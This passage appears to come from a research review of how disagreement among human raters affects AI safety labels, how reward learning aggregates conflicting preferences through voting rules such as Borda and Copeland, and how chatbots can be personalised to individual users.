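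People can also disagree without splitting into camps. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for items on which answers form two separate peaks. They used only the DICES questions about bias and found that most conversations had no such split. Across four datasets, including both parts of DICES, gender and race helped explain the splits that did occur. About 20 raters per item were enough to link a split to a group.

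Two groups can have the same average rating across a set of comments even if they disagree about which ones are objectionable. For example, women might object to one comment and men to another.

For the second part, DICES-990, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 93 raters in India and 80 in the US to judge 990 conversations. Each rater judged only some of the conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings before filtering. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) used these ratings and several other datasets to count the items that only one cultural group would label unsafe. They sorted countries into four groups using the World Values Survey's two axes, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression. For each item, they estimated the probability that most people in one group would object and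 most people in every other group would not. If the probability was above 50%, they called the item culturally sensitive.

In DICES-990, 130 conversations (13%) met this test. Only the Indian raters judged 107 of these unsafe, and only the American raters judged the other 23 unsafe. A developer with no Indian raters would probably have labelled the 107 safe. The rate was roughly 10% in most of the other datasets.

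Many of these cases are close calls. When Saakyan and colleagues required a probability of 70%, the overall rate fell to about 3%. Their method also includes groups with as few as three raters. If two of three raters in one group object and none of three in another do, the estimated probability is 64%, which is enough to count. This is less of a problem for DICES-990 because it has about 52 usable ratings per conversation.

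### Where experts and the crowd differ

Google's safety experts also labelled the DICES-350 conversations. One expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%.

The experts may have noticed dangers that most people missed. They also write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying rules the crowd didn't share. Part of the gap may come from majority voting, since a conversation that 45% of the crowd considers unsafe gets the label "safe". Lowering the threshold to 40% would make the crowd's label match the experts' on some conversations, but it would also flag some that the experts consider safe.

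*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) investigates why individual raters departed from the expert labels. For each rater, the researchers fitted a short list of readable rules that predicted when that person would answer "unsafe", then compared those rules with ones fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions could fix that. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The guidelines didn't settle whether such replies were acceptable.

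These patterns explain why some individuals were stricter than the experts, but not the much more common case in which the experts were stricter than the majority.

### Images in DIVE

Rastogi and colleagues used a similar design for DIVE, their dataset about harm in AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people in the US and the UK, in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. The dataset has 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image a model produced from it. Each person scored about 50 of them from 0 ("not at all harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful").

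The differences between groups were detectable but modest. Rastogi and colleagues compared women's and men's scores, matching for age, ethnicity and the image's topic, and found a 0.55 probability that the woman's score was higher, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and only 0.503 for Generation Z compared with Generation X. With about 32,000 judgements, even the generational difference was statistically significant.

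Small average differences between groups can change labels. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew a panel of five ratings of each image from one group and another five from everyone else, and a panel labelled the image unsafe if its average score passed a threshold. Of the 450 pairs about bias, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of other raters usually passed. That is about 6% of the pairs, a lot for a developer who relies on the labels to find biased images.

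Some combinations of traits showed larger differences. Generation Z raters as a whole agreed with one another barely more than with other people, with a group association index of 1.04. The index was 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z and 1.30 for Black millennials. Only these two combinations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Agreement among the Black Generation Z raters was still only 0.33, compared with 0.24 across all raters, so it would be a mistake to assume they share one view. Each image also had only about two raters from any one combination of age and ethnicity, so a small panel could easily miss such a group's views.

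Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged every image. Their majority vote missed many images that the DIVE crowd rated as biased, based on the crowd's most common score, but fewer of those it rated as sexually explicit or violent. Recognising a stereotype may require knowing more about the people it concerns than recognising nudity does.

However, the way the researchers chose the images exaggerates this gap. They looked for pairs that had divided earlier judges. For 366 of the 1,000 pairs, the person who submitted the pair had called it unsafe and all five trained raters had called it safe. By majority vote, the trained raters flagged 24% of the pairs in DIVE, compared with about 53% in the collection they came from. The researchers also had no demographic details for the trained raters, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of background.

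### Language models as safety judges

Developers increasingly use language models to label safety data because the models are much cheaper than human raters. Rastogi and colleagues tested Gemma, a small Google model, on the DIVE images. Its ranking of the images had a correlation of only 0.02 with the human raters' ranking, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When Gemma was prompted to answer as a member of a particular group, such as Asian women of Generation X, the correlation rose to 0.23. But only the prompts that mentioned a group included the meaning of the rating scale, from 0 (safe) to 4 (very unsafe), so the improvement may have had little to do with demographics.

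Saakyan and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, a similar task with text. The models had to predict whether most people in each cultural group would object. On the only dataset in this test with raters from all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a rule that labelled everything unsafe.

According to *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), model judges agreed with human raters 62% to 71% of the time on safety overall, and less than 60% of the time on self-harm. The models in these studies were small or are now out of date, so stronger ones may do better.

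### Harm to oneself and harm to others

DIVE's raters reported how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sets of answers.

| Raters | Average harm to self (0 to 4) | Average harm to others (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
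| Latino | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |

Every group rated the images as more harmful to others than to themselves. The groups also differed less when they judged harm to others. The gap between Black and white raters was 0.39 points for harm to self and 0.19 for harm to others. One explanation is that when raters judge harm to others, they are all estimating the reaction of roughly the same public. A developer who asks only about harm to others will therefore see less of the difference between groups, and the labels will include some harm that raters guessed at but nobody reported feeling.

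The researchers tested whether women's answers differed from men's because so many of the images showed women. After they removed the 350 pairs that were sexual or about gender, the gap between the two scores still differed between men and women by almost the same amount, so women's reactions to images of women can't be the main cause.

Raters' comments show that they also judged things the scale didn't mention. Some treated a distorted face as disturbing or as a sign of pain. Others judged the prompt as well as the picture, although they had been told to concentrate on the picture. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Similarly, some DICES raters marked a reply unsafe because of what the user had said. A third of DIVE's raters left no comments, so we can't tell from the comments how common these habits were.

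### What a severity score means

A five-point scale records more than a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", but people use it differently, so one person's 2 may mean the same as another's 4. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each rater group's scores in DIVE tracked severity. Severity can't be observed directly, so the study used a reference label of safe or unsafe for each image. One measure was whether images were more likely to have an unsafe label at each step up the scale. The other was how well a group's scores separated unsafe images from safe ones overall.

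When the policy-trained raters supplied the reference labels, Latino and East Asian groups could tell safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups, but a higher rating from them (3 rather than 2, for example) was the least reliable sign that an image was worse. When the rest of the crowd supplied the reference labels, Black groups did worst on both measures.

The Black raters' scores were the same in both tests, and only the standard of comparison changed. A low result may therefore mean that a group uses the scale unpredictably, or that it judges severity differently from the people who supplied the reference. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups. They suggest inspecting the images a group scored unexpectedly before deciding how to use its scores in training.

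### Turning disagreement into a decision

The simplest improvement is to store the distribution of answers with the label, for example "30 of 100 raters objected". Other developers can then apply their own threshold, and a model can learn to predict the share of people who would object. This requires many more than five raters per item, and developers must still decide whether to show or block each reply.

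One way to decide is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that a reply would harm a share $p$ of users, with an average harm of $h$ to each. If the developer blocks it, each of the other users loses a useful answer worth $b$. Blocking does more good than harm when $ph > (1-p)b$, or

$$p > \frac{b}{b+h}$$

If $h$ and $b$ are equal, the threshold is 50%, so using a majority vote treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If the harm is nine times as large as the loss, the threshold falls to 10%. A joke in poor taste might need objections from half the raters to be labelled unsafe, while a reply that could lead to an injury might need them from only a tenth. The formula assumes that everyone who objects would be harmed and nobody else would, which is only roughly true. It also adds up harm across people, so it doesn't account for whether the same group is harmed every time.

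Low thresholds work badly with few raters. The table shows how often five raters would flag a reply, depending on the share of the population that objects to it.

| Rule for labelling a reply unsafe | 5% object | 30% object | 60% object |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five raters object | 0.1% | 16% | 68% |
| At least two object | 2% | 47% | 91% |
| At least one objects | 23% | 83% | 99% |

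If one objection is enough to flag a reply, the developer flags most replies that offend 30% of people, but also nearly a quarter of those that offend almost nobody. With 100 raters and a threshold of 20 objections, the developer would flag about 99% of the replies that offend 30% of people and almost none of those that offend 5%.

A developer can also report the result for the most affected group. In the example at the start of this section, that figure would be 60% instead of 30%. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that a single label can hide whose values define harm. It cites a study in which men rated replies as less toxic than women did. In the same study, Black participants found replies more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did.

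The highest objection rate among many small groups will often be high by chance. Suppose 20% of people in each of 30 groups object to a reply, and the developer asks five people from each group. There is an 83% chance that most of the raters from at least one group will object. With 25 people per group, the chance falls to about 1%, but that takes 750 raters for one reply. A developer can use fewer raters by comparing fewer groups or by using a multilevel model, which pulls extreme results from small groups towards the overall average.

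Oesterling and colleagues propose a related method that adds the rules of under-represented groups to the rules that predict the majority's label. This method would flag some replies that the majority accepts but a smaller group considers harmful. However, the added rules can only make a policy stricter. A group that wants franker answers about sexual health, for example, could not use them to remove a restriction that the majority supports.

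When the first raters disagree about an item, developers can also send it to a second panel. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes a system that does this with language models as raters. Three models label an image, and if they still disagree after a debate, three stronger models decide by majority vote. The system keeps the votes and marks two-to-one decisions as uncertain. With human raters, a second panel recruited from the same narrow population would tend to miss what the first panel missed. Some contested items would also never reach the second panel, because the first few raters would happen to agree.

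A model could instead choose which items to send to a more diverse panel. Saakyan and colleagues trained small models to distinguish culturally sensitive items from those that every group considered safe. The better model would save a developer little work. It scored 0.72 on F1, which combines the share of sensitive items a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Half the items were sensitive, so flagging every item would have scored 0.67.

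### Do some safety questions have right answers?

Critics of this approach can object that safety isn't a matter of opinion. If 95 out of 100 raters don't know that a drug combination is lethal, the label should follow the five who do. A similar argument applies to a coded insult that only its targets recognise, though the people who know what it means may be ordinary raters from the targeted group rather than professional experts.

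The objection is right about facts, but many disputes about safety concern what a chatbot should do when the facts are clear, such as whether to correct a user who is wrong. In one DICES conversation, a user claims that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot talks kindly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Oesterling and colleagues report that millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

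Experts may disagree even on questions within their own field. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists with similar training and shared instructions rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality being rated. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.4. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

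In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches: putting immediate safety first, trying to keep the person engaged, and giving more weight to culture. An average of their scores might not match what any of them would recommend.

A study of three people can't show how psychiatrists in general would rate these replies. This kind of reliability score also falls when the replies are all of similar quality, even if the raters differ only slightly. But some gaps between raters were large, up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

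Low agreement doesn't prove that there is no right answer. Some replies to a suicidal person probably do prevent more deaths than others, and all three psychiatrists could be wrong about which ones. Finding out would require evidence about what happens to people after they receive different replies, and neither a panel of experts nor a public vote can supply that.

Developers can avoid some of this confusion by asking separate questions. Pharmacists can judge whether a dose is dangerous, and lawyers can judge whether a text is illegal. A broad group of raters can report whether a reply insults them, or how much risk they would accept for a useful answer. If developers combine these into one question about whether the reply is "safe", a pharmacist's warning about a lethal dose counts the same as any other rater's vote.

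## Combining conflicting judgements into one model

A developer who trains one model for everybody needs a rule for whose preference wins when raters disagree. Few developers choose this rule deliberately, but the training method applies one anyway. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, call this rule a "hidden ballot" inside the penalty that training minimises. A different penalty can produce a different winner from the same judgements, just as a different electoral system can from the same votes.

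### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model trained on pooled data ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores each response by its average chance of winning a comparison with another response.

Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how many people prefer the response in each row to the one in each column.

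| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

A beats each rival head to head, but B has the higher total because everyone prefers it to C. The reward model therefore gives B the highest reward.

This happens because the penalty is lowest when each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

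$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the share of people who prefer $i$ to $j$. If the two sides differed, changing $r_i$ could reduce the penalty. A response with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so the response with the most actual wins must get the highest reward. In the example, the rewards are about 0.99 for A, 1.52 for B and 0 for C. These rewards can't reproduce all three vote shares, and the model wrongly predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A.

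The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random. It also assumes that the model can give any reward to any response, with only a small penalty on extreme values. Real training meets these conditions only roughly.

B is a defensible winner because it is everyone's first or second choice, whereas A is the last choice of 45% of people. An and Du suggest that this preference for compromise is one reason chatbots can feel like "the safe average".

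The Borda count ignores how much people care because it depends only on where a response stands in each person's ranking. A student who can't afford college without the Pell Grant therefore has no more influence than one who finds the subject slightly dull. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if individual tastes vary in the same way for every response. The match can fail when one response matters a great deal to a few people.

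### Changing the winner without changing anyone's mind

If the developer leaves C out, A wins by 55% to 45%. Including C changes the winner, even though C cannot win because everybody prefers B to it. A developer can therefore help a response by adding a worse version of it. This could easily happen by accident, because language models often produce near-copies of the same reply. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a remedy from 2025 that changes the weights of comparisons so that copies have less effect.

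The frequency of each comparison also affects the rewards. In the example, A gets the higher reward if the developer compares A with B more than 4.5 times as often as either of them with C.

Raters can also change the result by lying. If the 55% falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 0.90 and C's rises to 1.00, so A wins with 1.10. Paid raters have little reason to lie, but an organised group rating replies in a public chatbot might. Other voting rules don't remove the problem. An and Du cite a theorem from the 1970s showing that voters can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that involves no chance and lets at least three options win, unless one person decides everything.

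### Majorities and unanimous preferences

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, judges voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a rule should always have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, the rule ranks it higher.
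- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule produces that ranking.

The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality but not majority consistency. In the example, majorities support the ranking A, B, C, but the Borda count gives B, A, C.

The results are worse for less flexible reward models. Ge and colleagues study a reward that is a weighted sum of a response's features, where training can change only the weights. They prove that training with the Bradley-Terry penalty, or with any of a broad family of similar penalties, can then violate both axioms. Their counterexample has six responses, three of them near-copies of the others. Every voter prefers one particular copy to its original, but the model has to use the same two weights for all six responses, and the weights that best fit all the comparisons rank that copy below its original.

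Counting only which response wins each majority vote restores majority consistency, but with this kind of reward, any rule that uses only those results must sometimes violate a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues therefore adapt Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. Their version considers only the responses that some set of weights could rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one with the highest Copeland score. It fills the other places in the same way.

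This satisfies both axioms, but it requires knowing what the majority thinks about each pair. In PRISM, where almost every reply has only one rater, a developer would have to estimate the majority view. Ge and colleagues present their results as theory and do not claim to outperform existing training methods.

Majority preferences can also be circular, so that no ranking agrees with all of them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a method that breaks the circle by discarding some majority results, and a proof that the method never discards a unanimous preference.

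Majority consistency is not obviously fair. If the same 55% of people agree with one another on every question, a majority-consistent rule gives them what they want every time.

### How much benefit a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much benefit people can lose when a method ignores how strongly they care. They assume that each response gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and that people choose between two responses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a number $s$. The larger $s$ is, the more reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method achieves.

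Suppose $s$ is 5. For 20% of people, response A has a benefit of 1 and B has none. For everyone else, A has no benefit and B has a benefit of 0.1. The first group chooses A 99% of the time. The second group cares so little that it still chooses A 38% of the time, so the overall vote is almost tied. Yet A's average benefit is 0.20 and B's is 0.08, so a developer who picks B loses 60% of the possible benefit.

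If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible responses. This is about 2.5 when $s$ is 5, and unlimited data would not lower it.

Rater identifiers might help because, with several comparisons from each person, a developer could look for a minority that consistently and strongly prefers one response. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit still applies to any method that gives little or no weight to a response that loses to every other response. To do better, a developer would sometimes have to give substantial weight to a response that the majority rejects in every comparison.

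Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a language model whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other permitted model, and it does not use a reward. Standard RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, their distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or about 6.4 when $s$ is 5. With that penalty, their distortion can grow exponentially as $s$ increases, and for some ways of choosing pairs it has no limit.

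The penalty makes such a difference because a reward model gives up accuracy on rare comparisons to fit common ones. Suppose raters nearly always compare A and B with a third response, C, and hardly ever with each other. The reward model may then rank A and B in the wrong order. This does little harm if C is best and the language model can learn to produce it. But if C is very unlike what the language model produced at the start, the penalty effectively limits the choice to A and B, and training may pick the wrong one.

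These are worst cases that the researchers constructed mathematically, so they don't show how much benefit real chatbots lose.

### Helping the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the average with a rule that favours whichever group is worst off. They train a separate reward model for each group of raters, then adjust the language model to make the lowest group's reward as high as possible:

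$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r_g(y)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, $y$ is a response it produces, and $r_g$ is the reward model for group $g$. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also applies. If one policy gives a large group a reward of 8 and a small group 2, and another gives them 6 and 5, this rule chooses the second.

The developer doesn't have to know the groups in advance. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation alternates between estimating which group each judgement came from and retraining the groups' reward models.

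In an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, most of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. Standard training produced positive reviews and ignored length, even though short positive reviews would have satisfied both groups. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the gap between the pooled reward and a group's own reward can be larger when the group is smaller or its preferences are more unusual.

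The max-min rule compares reward levels between groups, but people's comparisons of responses reveal only differences in reward within each group. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards changes none of the model's predictions about that group, yet it makes the group look better off and could change which group the rule helps. The developer therefore has to choose a common baseline, such as each group's improvement over the starting model, and the comparisons can't show which baseline is right. A very small group with unusual tastes could also determine the result for everyone.

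Finding the groups may be hard too. Ferrara and colleagues tested a similar method on 60 simulated raters, made up of three classes of 20, and it put between 54 and 58 of them into a single class. *MPO* (2025) adds that max-min training takes a lot of compute and can be unstable, because it uses several reward models with competing objectives.

### Learning a range of rewards

Instead of one reward per response, a model can learn a distribution of rewards. In one version of this method, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning, the model gives each response an average reward $\mu$ and a spread $v$. The predicted chance that A beats B is

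$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{v_A^2 + v_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If A's average reward is higher by 1, it has a 92% chance of winning when both spreads are 0.5, and a 64% chance when both are 2. A wide spread warns the developer that something missing from the data affects how people judge the response.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's HH data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in reward when the model trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data, and 53% with both. The drop showed that the method could detect the mixture without labels for the two tasks.

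They also gave the reward models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25% of the prompts. The most successful distributional model cut this to 13% by scoring each reply near the bottom of its range of predicted scores, as an unusually critical judge might. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against the standard model's 68%. When the same model scored replies by their average, it preferred the harmful one 32% of the time, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring rule, which a developer has to choose.

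That rule can also penalise a reply that a minority badly needs, simply because other people dislike it.

### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the developer decide openly whose judgements count. They trained a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would score the toxicity of a new comment. A developer allocates seats on a jury, for example six women and six men, and the software draws raters to fill them. It predicts and averages their scores, repeats this with many juries of the same composition, and takes the median result. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision.

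Eighteen moderators of online communities used the system to design juries with 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white members and 31.5 times its share of non-binary members. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The model's predictions of individual jurors' scores were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gave everyone the same prediction. Some of that improvement may come simply from learning which raters are strict. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fixed adjustment for each rater made individual predictions far more accurate.

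The jurors never see the comment, so the verdict depends on how accurately the model predicts their judgements. Reserving seats for a group also doesn't help if the dataset contains too few of its members to show how their views vary. The developer still chooses the seats, although that choice is visible.

The rules described so far give different results for the earlier example, in which 55% rank the responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A.

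| Rule | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count, as in standard reward learning | B | It wins the most comparisons overall |
| Copeland's rule | A | It beats both rivals |
| Nash learning, with no limit on changing the model | A | No other response beats it |
| Max-min, with 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third choice | B | The worse-off group still gets its second choice |
| Majority vote of a jury between A and B | A or B | It depends on which group has more seats |

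### What changes in a trained model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several of these choices in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. In their study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rated five replies to prompts about gender, scoring every reply on five qualities. The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized language models on different versions of the ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

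Models trained on women's ratings produced text that was 0.035 less toxic on the study's scale than text from models trained on men's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' ratings.

The method of handling disagreement had a larger effect.

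| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. Averaging the ratings hides who disagreed, yet it worked about as well as keeping every rating. Training only on unanimous ratings worked worst, but raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so this method left much less training data.

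The rating scale had a smaller effect. Reducing the five-point scale to a choice between "agree" and "disagree" cut the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198. That version also discarded neutral answers, so again the model had less to learn from.

A model could produce very mild text and still fail to reflect what many raters wanted, so lower toxicity doesn't show that it represents them fairly. The study shows that the aggregation rule changes a model's behaviour, but not which rule is fairest to people.

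### Removing a shared bias

Sometimes a developer doesn't want to follow the raters at all. If most of them favour longer answers regardless of quality, every rule above will tend to reward length. BA-DPO, the method that estimates a bias for each rater, tries to prevent this by changing the DPO penalty to

$$-\log \sigma(m + \theta_k \Delta)$$

Here $m$ is the number in the large brackets of the DPO formula, and $\theta_k$ is rater $k$'s bias towards some feature, such as length. $\Delta$ is 1 if only the preferred response has the feature, −1 if only the other response has it, and 0 otherwise. If a rater's bias towards length is 1, then at the start of training a vote for a short answer over a long one has 2.7 times the effect of the opposite vote, because the bias can't explain a vote for the short answer.

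Ferrara and colleagues tested this on replies signed with names that suggested the writer's gender and race, using simulated raters who tended to favour names typical of women. Standard DPO raised a small model's probability of signing with such a name from 0.50 to 0.96, compared with about 0.55 for BA-DPO. On MultiPref, which has real raters, DPO made the same model's answers 96 tokens (word fragments) longer on average, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. BA-DPO corrects only for the features that the developer lists.

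A model trained with one bias number for all raters worked about as well as one trained with a separate number for each. The finished model has no information about who made each judgement, so it can learn only the bias that raters share. The separate numbers did help predict how particular raters would vote.

The votes also can't show how large the shared bias is. If every rater favours long answers, long answers may be better or all the raters may be biased, and the votes would look the same either way. They show only that one rater favours length more than another. The developer therefore has to decide how often the feature should appear, for example as often as in the starting model's answers. Ferrara and colleagues call this "a normative decision" and say the people affected should take part in it.

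### Should there be one model at all?

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should stop looking for better ways to average people's preferences. Some people want a short definition and others a long explanation with examples, and neither group is wrong. A model trained for the average user may suit no real person. PRISM offers some support, since its US participants chose even their most popular model only 45% of the time.

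Gârbacea also cites Arrow's 1950 theorem, which proves that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Gârbacea acknowledges that these conditions don't apply exactly to reward models, and uses the theorem to support the more modest claim that every way of combining preferences involves a value judgement.

Pooling conflicting judgements into one model can cause two different problems, depending on which responses the developer offers and how people rank them. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a model that always answers directly suits the majority very well and fails the minority. A model that gives moderately qualified answers may disappoint everyone slightly. Personalisation could help in both cases, though the measured gains so far are small.

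Gârbacea considers the objection that people need shared standards. If a chatbot behaves differently for every user, regulators can't easily audit it, and users can't know whether it treats them as it treats others. Gârbacea replies that developers can personalise style and tone while keeping the same standards of accuracy and safety for everyone.

With personalisation, someone still has to write the common standards, and people disagree about those too. A user's preferences also can't settle what a chatbot should do when its answer affects someone else, such as the target of a harassing message. Even a fully personalised system needs a default for new users. Personalisation therefore reduces the number of questions that need a collective answer, but leaves many of the most contested ones.

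In 2025, OpenAI used public rankings to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people ranked possible replies to contested prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with the order the Model Spec implied and looked for changes to the text that would resolve the differences. It adopted some changes and declined or postponed others.

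Written rules have an advantage over a reward model, because anyone can read them and object to a particular sentence. But the participants didn't vote on the final wording. OpenAI took the last step in combining the public's judgements by deciding which disagreements justified a change.

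## Training a model to fit each person

Training a separate model on each person's judgements would be the most direct way to personalise a chatbot, but nobody supplies enough judgements for that. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) write in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that it usually takes thousands of comparisons, while PRISM's raters supplied a few dozen scores each. Practical methods therefore learn mostly from everyone's data and fit only a small part to each user. That part can be text in the prompt, a few numbers that weight shared reward functions, a vector computed from the user's past choices, or a vector learned inside the language model.

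Many of these methods personalise only the reward model, which scores replies but can't write them. To produce a personalised answer, a developer can have an ordinary language model write several replies and show the user the one with the highest personal score. This is called best-of-N sampling, and it requires the model to write N replies for every one the user sees. Other methods use the personal score to steer the language model as it writes, or to train it.

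Most studies report accuracy, the share of a user's held-out comparisons for which the method predicts the response the user chose. Guessing gives 50%.

### Text in the prompt

The simplest method adds a description of the user to the prompt. The description can contain demographic facts, the user's own instructions, or a profile that a language model has written from the user's past choices. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared these kinds of description on a sample of PRISM, using OpenAI's o3 model to predict real users' choices.

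| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| Self-description of values | 63.2% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| Slider scores for qualities such as factuality | 63.6% |
| A persona that o3 inferred | 64.0% |
| Written instructions for how an AI should behave | 64.2% |
| Persona, instructions and slider scores together | 66.2% |

No single kind of information raised accuracy by as much as two percentage points, and the differences between the kinds are too small to rank them with confidence.

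Demographics are the easiest information to collect. The typical problem with using them is stereotyping, because the model has to guess a person's preferences from what it associates with their group. The studies of disagreement suggest that those guesses are weak.

With written instructions, a model doesn't have to guess what a person prefers, and the instructions seem to stay accurate over time. When *PRISM-X* showed returning participants the instructions they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. However, many people find it hard to write good prompts, and some can't say what they like until they see it.

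A profile written from past choices could fill that gap. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for users with only 5 to 15 comparisons. A language model first guesses which response the user chose in each comparison and explains why. The software discards explanations that came with wrong guesses. It does this for ten random subsets of the user's comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the user's choices in comparisons it held back. The language model turns those explanations into a persona. Finally, the software tests which of the user's past choices help most as examples and includes them in the prompt.

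Ryan and colleagues tested this on real choices from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed chatbots. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Information in the prompt | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Past choices only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

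With this model, all of the improvement came from the examples rather than the persona. A persona did help a smaller Llama on Chatbot Arena, raising accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2%. The margins of error were about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and just over 1 point on PRISM. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately kept only comparisons on which five language models had disagreed.

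A reward model trained on pooled choices reached 71.5% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding personas to its input raised these figures by less than a percentage point, well within the margin of error. A developer with thousands of ordinary comparisons should therefore train on those first.

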